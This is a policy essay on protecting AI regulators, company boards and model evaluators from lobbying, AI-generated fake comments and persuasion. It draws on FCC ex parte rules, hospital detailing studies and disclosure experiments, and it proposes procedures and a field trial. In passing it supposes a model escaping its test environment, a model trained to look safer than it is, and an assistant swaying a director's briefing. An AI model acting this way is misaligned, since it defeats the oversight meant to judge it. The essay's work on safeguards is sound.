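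The bill as introduced has two gaps. It defines a mass comment as one of many identical or "substantively identical" submissions, so a campaign could escape the label if an AI gave each letter a different argument. A person can also submit an AI-written letter under somebody else's name, and the agency would correctly record that a person submitted it.

California's Senate Bill 1159 bans the use of AI to fake a person's comment and lets agencies use the detection tools that state law requires large AI developers to provide. An Assembly committee's analysis describes those tools as recognising audio, images and video made with a developer's own AI, so they may be of little use on written comments. The bill's opponents, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding who is human and might have to interrogate people to find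 out. California's open-meeting law lets people speak to a local board under an alias. The committee conceded that the bill's effect was not entirely clear, since no agency currently treats AI systems as people.

A second California law, signed in July 2026, may do more about forged comments because enforcing it doesn't require proof that anyone used AI. The state already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support (GovBuddy, *AB 1736*, 2026), and the new law extends the ban to the companies that employ lobbyists. According to a staff summary (California State Assembly, 2026), it also forbids messages to state officials that use a fake identity, or a real person's name without permission. The investor could no longer leave all the legal risk to his consultant. However, the summary mentions only state officials, so the ban on using people's names without permission might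 not cover emails to a regional air board.

### Letting AI read the comments

An agency that receives 20,000 comments has an obvious reason to summarise them with AI. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. It later used Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, for about £240.

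A summary of the main themes in public comments can be accurate and still omit a comment that matters. If 19,999 people write about jobs and one describes a fault in the model's safety test, the summary can leave out the fault, even though American law would have required the agency to answer that comment. A more useful measure of a tool is how many significant comments it misses, which an agency could test by adding known examples to an old docket.

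A sponsor can also write submissions to mislead such tools. Even when no one tries to mislead it, an AI that combines many people's views may favour those who write more. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and another AI wrote the group's budget for AI safety. A person's preferences had more influence on the budget if she told her agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if her agent spoke later. Dividing a budget differs from summarising a docket, but an agency should check whether its tool gives long comments extra weight.

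### How one regulator limits private contact

None of these checks applies to a meeting that never enters the docket. Ex parte contact is communication with a decision-maker about a pending matter without the other parties present or informed. The FCC, which decides both disputes between companies and rules for whole industries, treats private contact differently depending on the proceeding.

In a "restricted" proceeding, such as a contested licence application, the FCC forbids private presentations about the merits. Most rulemakings are "permit-but-disclose", which means a lobbyist may meet a commissioner or her staff but must file a memo within two business days that lists everyone present and summarises what he said. A list of topics is not enough, and the FCC generally expects more than a sentence or two. Until 2011 visitors had to summarise only new data and arguments, so if a lobbyist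 repeated his old case, the public might not learn which points he had stressed.

The FCC also has a quiet period, which starts when the commission announces the agenda for its next meeting, normally a week ahead, and bars most outside presentations on the listed items. In many proceedings, members of Congress may still call, and staff may ask outsiders for information. A week is too short for earlier persuasion to fade much, since about 40% of the effect in the *Levers* experiments remained after a month.

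The quiet period is less fair when some parties know the timetable in advance. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some interested parties had learned from FCC staff which items were coming up for a vote before the commission announced them. They could arrange a last meeting before the quiet period began, while rivals without contacts on the staff learned of the vote too late to reply.

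General federal ethics rules cover gifts and jobs. An FCC employee may accept a gift worth up to $20 from a company the agency regulates, but no more than $50 worth from that company in a year. Senior officials may not lobby their former agency for a year after leaving. They may never represent someone else before the government in a specific case they personally worked on, such as one company's application. That lifetime ban doesn't cover general rules, so a commissioner who wrote a rule for all AI models could eventually lobby about it for an AI developer.

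These rules all depend on someone recognising a contact as a contact, and an impostor with a cloned voice won't file a memo.

### When hospitals shut out sales representatives

The best evidence that limits on contact change decisions comes from medicine. Drug companies send representatives to promote their products to doctors in person, a practice called detailing. Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted these visits, at different times and to different degrees. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used these differences to estimate the restrictions' effects.

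Researchers compared prescriptions before and after each policy took effect, then subtracted the change over the same period among similar doctors who faced no such policy. This removes trends common to both groups, such as any nationwide move to cheaper drugs. The study covered 2,126 physicians at 19 medical centres, a comparison group of 24,593 others, and 262 drugs in eight classes, according to Becker's Spine Review's *7 insights into physician prescribing patterns under pharmaceutical detailing policies*.

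Before restrictions on pharmaceutical detailing, a promoted drug had an average of 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions were associated with a drop of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of that share, while unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. Psychiatric News' *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (2017) describes the changes as modest, though significant in six of the eight drug classes.

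The details of the policy seem to have mattered a lot. Eleven of the hospitals restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way to enforce both. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven hospitals, but at only one of the eight others. A later review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, likewise found significant reductions mainly where restrictions were comprehensive, though only six of its 44 comparisons concerned such policies. Doctors also have to know that a policy exists. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites interviews at two Californian universities in which fewer than half of the clinical researchers could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest rules.

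Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, an announcement from one of the researchers' universities, says the restrictions caused doctors to switch, but the study's title describes only an association. The policies were not assigned at random, and a hospital that bans sales visits may also start teaching its doctors about costs or change its list of preferred drugs. But representatives could still reach many of these doctors by phone or at outside events, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of a complete ban.

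This is still better than most of the evidence on jurors, because trained professionals were making real decisions that affected their patients, but it doesn't show that the decisions improved. A systematic review, *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, found that places with such restrictions were slower to adopt new medicines, which is good if the old drug works as well and bad if it doesn't. An agency that refuses to meet AI companies could also be slower to learn about a real improvement.

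A doctor also makes thousands of small choices, so a change of a few percent shows up in the data. A commissioner casts one vote on one model, and nobody can convert a 9% fall in a drug's market share into the probability that she would vote differently. Still, the investor's in-person meeting with her is more like a sales representative's visit than a newspaper article.

### When disclosure backfires

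The same review of new medicines mentions a study in which restricting gifts reduced doctors' use of new drugs more than requiring disclosure did. Disclosure is easier to adopt because nobody has to give anything up, but experiments suggest it is unreliable.

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The students saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high.

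| Advisers' pay | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Students who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice more. But advisers also exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed, perhaps because they felt the warning made exaggeration fair, or because they expected the discount. The final estimates were higher than when the conflict was kept secret.

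Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) ran experiments in which advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would gain from it. People who learned of the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but followed it more often, because refusing would have looked like an accusation or denied the adviser the reward. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A commissioner should therefore learn about the investor's stake from her staff rather than from the investor.

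Expert evaluators may ignore a disclosure. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with reviewers judging real submissions to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Half saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements, and half did not. The two groups' average quality ratings differed by 0.04 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance. The reviewers may have judged the papers on their merits, or they may not have known how much a conflict such as a consulting fee should lower a score.

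In another experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 physicians summaries of invented drug trials. The physicians were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had paid for the trial, even when the trial was rigorous. A panel that reacted this way would undervalue a company's sound safety tests, which are often the only tests available.

These results seem to conflict with the British chatbot experiment, in which revealing the AI's instructions halved its effect. One difference is that the chatbot couldn't respond to the disclosure by exaggerating more, as a human adviser can. People also learned from the notice which side the chatbot would argue and that it had been instructed to hide this, which is more useful than knowing that someone has a financial interest. And they didn't have to worry about offending the chatbot by rejecting its advice, as they might with a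 human adviser.

Disclosure may work better when it discourages advisers from accepting conflicts of interest. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict. When they knew they would have to disclose it, more of them turned it down, and people received better advice.

### Has anyone tested ex parte rules?

No experiment seems to have tested whether ex parte bans, meeting logs or quiet periods change an agency's decisions. Courts and agencies defend these rules mainly on grounds of fairness, which is a good argument but doesn't show whether the rules affect decisions. The hospital study is the closest substitute for such an experiment, and it gives more support to restricting contact than to recording it.

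A log could protect a decision even if it doesn't make commissioners more sceptical. The FCC's memo lets a rival learn what the investor said and answer it before the vote, so its value depends on whether it is accurate and whether rivals read it in time. A researcher could compare FCC proceedings before and after the stricter 2011 rule, counting how often opponents replied to private presentations and how often the final text adopted arguments nobody had answered. An agency could go further by randomly assigning similar proceedings to a one-week or four-week quiet period, without denying any party the right to be heard.

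## How could a regulator, a board and an AI evaluator be protected?

No American law yet gives a panel like the investor's five commissioners the job of approving AI models. For now, government officials, company boards and the evaluators who test the models decide such questions. Safeguards have to suit these decision-makers as well as any regulator that Congress creates later.

### Who decides AI questions now

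In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Under Section 3(c), quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, from public access. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, considers this a licensing system that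 is voluntary in name only.

The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who has access to the framework as something the public didn't know. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the framework limited private contact with the officials who approve a release.

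The agency that issues a rule may not be the one that wrote it. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A log of the bureau's visitors would not include anyone who lobbied only those two bodies.

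*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, with "due process" for the companies, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). If a secretary decides alone, there is no majority vote to protect the decision, and the investor has to persuade one person instead of three.

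Boards are also taking on a formal role. In September, leaders of six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for an independent auditor to assess each company's safety controls and an independent committee of directors to oversee them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed on deadlines with a White House task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They are to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

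### What the existing rules cover

A federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of their spouse or minor children, with exceptions such as small shareholdings. Ethics rules also normally keep an official out of a case involving a company she worked for in the past year, unless her agency authorises her to take part. These rules cover money and relationships. They don't require an official to step aside because someone has persuaded her, and they shouldn't, because petitioning the government would then be pointless.

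The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, forbids private contact about the merits when a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. In other proceedings, the limits mostly come from an agency's own rules, like those of the FCC. In 2018 Congress exempted most export control decisions from the act's provisions on public comment, private contact and court review, so the government acted against Mythos and Fable using a power with unusually few procedural protections. Congress could avoid this with a new regulator by requiring it to decide on the record.

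The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises its regulators on general-purpose models. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests.

Board independence usually means independence from the company. The main American stock exchanges don't count a director as independent if the company has employed her in the past three years, but their definition doesn't restrict who may write to her. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general had OpenAI agree that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. This is similar to a judge's instruction to disregard evidence, which reduced the influence of a wiretapped admission on mock jurors but didn't remove it.

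Most American rules for private evaluators are still proposals. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let AI companies pay their evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This condition would rule out a bonus for a favourable report. But even without such a bonus, forensic experts favoured the side they thought had hired them, and a company that dislikes an honest evaluator can hire someone else next time.

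### A regulator ruling on a release

Suppose Congress gives the five-member panel legal authority over one company's application and 60 days to decide. In the table, support for a safeguard is direct if someone has tested it on officials making similar decisions, borrowed if the evidence comes from other people or other kinds of decision, and absent if there is no evidence. No safeguard has direct support. The costs are rough estimates.

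| Days | Who can reach the members | Safeguard | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Anyone who wrote before the case began | Members list their contacts and financial interests | A few hours each, and perhaps the loss of a member | Borrowed from surveys of potential jurors |
| 1–45 | The company, the investor, commenters and impostors | A case lawyer puts every outside message in the docket | One lawyer for about six weeks | Borrowed from hospitals that restricted sales visits |
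| 15–45 | The parties, through their submissions | Equal page limits, an appointed opponent and a check of each claim | About 40 staff hours and the opponent's fee | Borrowed from AI debates judged by the public; absent for the claim check |
| 46–60 | The President, members of Congress and other panel members | A quiet period, and private written votes before discussion | Two weeks with almost no new evidence | Absent for the quiet period; borrowed for the private votes |
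| 60 | Nobody new | Published reasons that a court can review | Writing time and possible lawsuits | Borrowed, weakly, from experiments on judges |

The case lawyer's job is to end private access to members, and she doesn't need to judge which arguments are good. If the investor writes to one member, the lawyer puts the letter in the docket, where all five members and the investor's opponents can read it. She holds back only messages she can show are forged, and publishes a list of them with her reasons.

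She can't intercept a phone call to a member's home. If a former colleague calls about the case, members should hang up and call back on a number they already have. This takes a minute and should expose most cloned voices, though there seems to be no evidence on whether officials would do it consistently.

Checking the claims takes 40 hours if each side makes 40 numbered claims and each claim takes half an hour to check. The appointed opponent probably costs more, because she needs time to study the company's test records.

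The quiet period needs an exception for emergencies. If an engineer discovers on day 55 that the model has escaped from its test environment, the panel has to hear about it. She could send a written notice to all members and parties at the same time, and the company could have two days to answer.

If the Commerce Secretary decides alone, there are no other votes to collect, but career staff could publish a recommendation before the Secretary rules. The Secretary would then have to explain any departure from it. The President could still call the night before the ruling, and courts probably couldn't police that call, as the judges in *Sierra Club* conceded. But the published recommendation would give reporters and members of Congress a reason to ask what had changed.

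### A board voting on deployment

A board's main persuaders are the company's own managers, who write the board's papers, choose who presents them and usually want the launch to go ahead. Directors can't refuse to talk to the managers they are supposed to oversee. The investor can also write to the directors, and if he owns enough of the company, he may be a director himself.

The model under review could also influence the vote. A director who asks the company's own AI assistant to summarise a 400-page safety file may get her briefing from the system she is about to vote on. She should have a person summarise the file instead, or check the assistant's summary against one from another developer's model.

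The board could give the first review to the independent committee that the accord describes. Before the test results arrive, its members write down which results would make them delay the launch. The auditor then sends her report straight to them, and each director records a provisional view before reading management's recommendation. This procedure adapts linear sequential unmasking from forensic science. It might take one extra meeting and a day of each director's time. The supporting evidence comes from experiments on forensic experts rather than directors.

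Next, the committee hears from someone who thinks the launch is a mistake, and gives them as much time as management. The evidence for this step is again indirect, since it comes from AI debates judged by members of the public. An employee would know more than an outsider but would need protection from retaliation. If the investor has a seat on the board, he should be absent for both the discussion and the vote, because bias can spread through discussion. The other directors could forward any shareholder messages they receive in the final week to the company secretary, who puts them in the board's file.

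Finally, the committee writes down its reasons and sends them to someone who will check them, such as the auditor or a regulator. The prospect of review may have helped sitting judges ignore forbidden information, but there is no direct evidence that it would help directors.

For a company racing a competitor, the biggest drawback of these steps could be the delay. If they add two weeks to a launch, management will want to skip them when competition is most intense, which is also when directors are under the most pressure to approve the launch. The board should therefore adopt the procedure before it has a particular launch to consider.

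Many independent directors receive part of their pay in shares, so a successful launch makes them richer. The company could pay committee members a fixed cash fee instead. This would be cheap, but there is no evidence on how much it would change their votes.

### An evaluator judging a safety claim

Suppose a company claims that its model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1% of trials. The company can influence the evaluator through its fee, its explanations and its control over access to the model. The investor can reach her with commentary, as he can reach anyone. The model's training may also have made its answers look safer than they are. Five steps could protect her:

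1. The agency draws an evaluator at random from a qualified pool and pays her from a fund to which all AI companies contribute.
2. She writes down the test plan and the pass mark before she sees any results.
3. She scores the model's raw answers without reading the company's interpretation. A colleague independently scores a random tenth of them.
4. She reads the company's explanation and logs every score she changes, with her reason.
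5. She sends her report to the agency and the company at the same time. The company can dispute it only in writing.

Unusually good evidence from another field supports the first step. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system, in which the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also cut their pollution. The auditors were professionals doing their ordinary work, but the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than a judgement about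 whether an AI model's answer is dangerous.

Under the voluntary accord, a company could refuse an evaluator it hadn't chosen. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied organisations ask for audits to be mandatory as well as independent (ARI, 2026). The pool of evaluators may also be small at first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. It also warns that a requirement to assess models is limited by the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

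The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas Hashim and colleagues report that the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. An evaluator inside a company can see more, but she will also socialise every day with the people whose work she judges, which could make her less impartial. The agency could rotate its evaluators, but each new one would have to learn the company's systems.

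Scoring 2,000 answers at three minutes each takes 100 hours, so having a colleague score a tenth of them adds only ten hours. The check is worthwhile because a small bias can decide the result. If the evaluator overlooks a quarter of the dangerous answers, a true rate of 1.2% will look like 0.9%, and the model will pass. The colleague may overlook the same answers if those answers are persuasive enough. To detect this, the agency could mix in 40 answers it knows to be dangerous and count how many each evaluator catches.

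A reporting deadline can also help protect evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft would require them to notify Commerce of certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing their assessment. This would leave a company little time to persuade an evaluator to abandon her findings.

### How much could a safeguard change a vote?

If the seven members of a board or agency vote independently and decide by simple majority, a motion passes half the time when each member has a 50% chance of voting yes. If a campaign raises each member's chance to 55%, the motion passes about 61% of the time. A safeguard that halves the increase, so that each member's chance is 52.5%, lowers this to about 55%.

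Each figure is the sum of the chances of four, five, six and seven yes votes. The chance of exactly k yes votes is C(7,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(7 − k), where p is each member's chance of voting yes and C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of seven. If every approval the campaign adds is a mistake, the safeguard in this example prevents about five wrongly approved motions in every hundred.

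The calculation assumes that all seven members are equally undecided, that the campaign moves them all by the same amount, and that nobody abstains or changes her mind in discussion. The five-point shift is also an assumption. It can't be derived from the 13-point change in agreement after AI conversations, because a change in attitude doesn't always change a vote. A member whose support for release rises from 20 to 33 will probably still vote no, while one who moves from 49 to 51 may switch.

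The least realistic assumption is that members decide independently, because they usually share staff and briefings. If the investor's letter raises one member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 65% and the other six stay at 50%, the motion's chance of passing rises to only about 55%. But if the same claims get into a staff summary and move all seven members to 65%, the chance rises to 80%. The sponsor would therefore gain far more by influencing the one employee who writes the summary than by influencing one member.

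In the extreme case, all seven members follow the staff's recommendation, and having seven gives no more protection than having one. The agency could have two employees write separate summaries from the original documents, with some members reading one and some the other. This doubles the writing time and works less well if both employees use the same AI tool. Checking a shared summary before anyone reads it may give more protection for the effort than training every member to resist persuasion.

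### The case against insulation

Safeguards that make decision-makers harder to reach can also exclude the public. A company's lawyers will easily handle page limits, numbered claims and filing deadlines, but a parent whose child came to harm after using the model may give up, or may not learn about the case until the comment period has closed.

Insiders may meanwhile keep their access. Anthropic circulated its draft bill privately among lawmakers before the press obtained it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft as weaker than one of the existing bills and arguably making it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Whatever the draft's merits, few members of the public could get their own proposal in front of the same people. A quiet period at the new regulator would not affect the relationships that companies had already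 built in Congress and the White House.

Protection from outside influence can also become an excuse for secrecy. In September, 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the President to publish the testing framework. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they warn that sharing it only with the largest AI companies may "enable regulatory capture" and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which a president blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. If the government kept its rules and reasons secret, nobody outside it could show that this had happened.

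These are strong objections to secrecy, and secrecy also doesn't protect officials from the companies already talking to them. OpenAI discussed its launch plans with the government while the public had no framework to read. A better safeguard would end the companies' private access and keep a public, written route open to everyone.

An agency can publish its criteria, its log of contacts and the reasons for each decision. It may have to withhold test results that would help an attacker, and the 28 organisations accept that. It could then say what kind of information it has withheld and let a judge read the withheld material in private. A public record is useful only if somebody reads it, and a small charity has less time to do so than a competitor's legal department.

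The agency can also limit the strictest protection to the final stage. In the 60-day design, anyone can file evidence for the first 45 days, and the panel could use that time to hold public hearings or pay for technical help for groups that can't afford it. This addresses much of the worry about silencing the public. But insiders often help decide which questions the agency asks, and a quiet period at the end comes too late to prevent that. The log of contacts therefore has to start when the agency begins to draft its questions.

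Losing information is harder to avoid. The company's engineers know the model best, and they may be more candid in a private meeting than in one their competitors can read about. The agency could send its staff to those meetings and publish a summary. To limit the effect of persuasion on the staff, it could have some employees gather the evidence and others write the summary for the panel.

### A trial on real panels

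Few panels decide AI questions, so a trial large enough to be useful would have to include similar bodies, such as planning commissions, air-quality boards, research funding panels and company safety committees. Researchers could use training exercises instead of live cases, with each existing panel deciding two invented applications to release an AI model, a few weeks apart.

One of the two files, chosen at random, would come with a persuasion campaign. An AI system would write to each member separately, add comments to the docket and place misleading commentary where the panel's staff would find it. Both files would also include a true report of a defect from an outsider, to test whether the safeguards make members ignore honest warnings. A randomly chosen half of the panels would follow their usual rules. The other half would use a case lawyer, an appointed opponent, a check of each claim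 and private provisional votes.

Before discussing each file, every member would privately rate her support for release from 0 to 100. The main result would be how much more the campaign raised these ratings on panels using their usual rules than on protected panels. The researchers would also record the final votes. In each panel's written reasons, they would count how many of the campaign's false claims appeared and how often the real defect was mentioned.

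If the campaign moves ratings by 12 points under the usual rules and the safeguards halve that effect, the trial would need about 1,000 people, or 142 panels of seven, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.3 between a member's two ratings, and a modest tendency for members of the same panel to respond alike. Paying each member $500 per exercise would cost about $1 million. Detecting an effect on the panels' final votes would take many more panels.

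Members would have to consent to the deception, and a consent form that mentioned hidden persuasion would warn both groups. The researchers could ask for consent in broad terms weeks before the exercises, saying that some documents may be unreliable, as in real files, and explain everything afterwards. The campaign might still affect these members less than it would affect members who had no reason for suspicion.

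Members would also know that nothing was at stake, as mock jurors do. An agency that already plans to adopt the safeguards could partly make up for this by choosing at random which panels start first. For a few months, researchers could then compare real decisions made with and without the safeguards, and count how many of the claims in each panel's reasons the other side had a chance to answer. This trial would not require forged letters, and every panel would eventually get the same protection.
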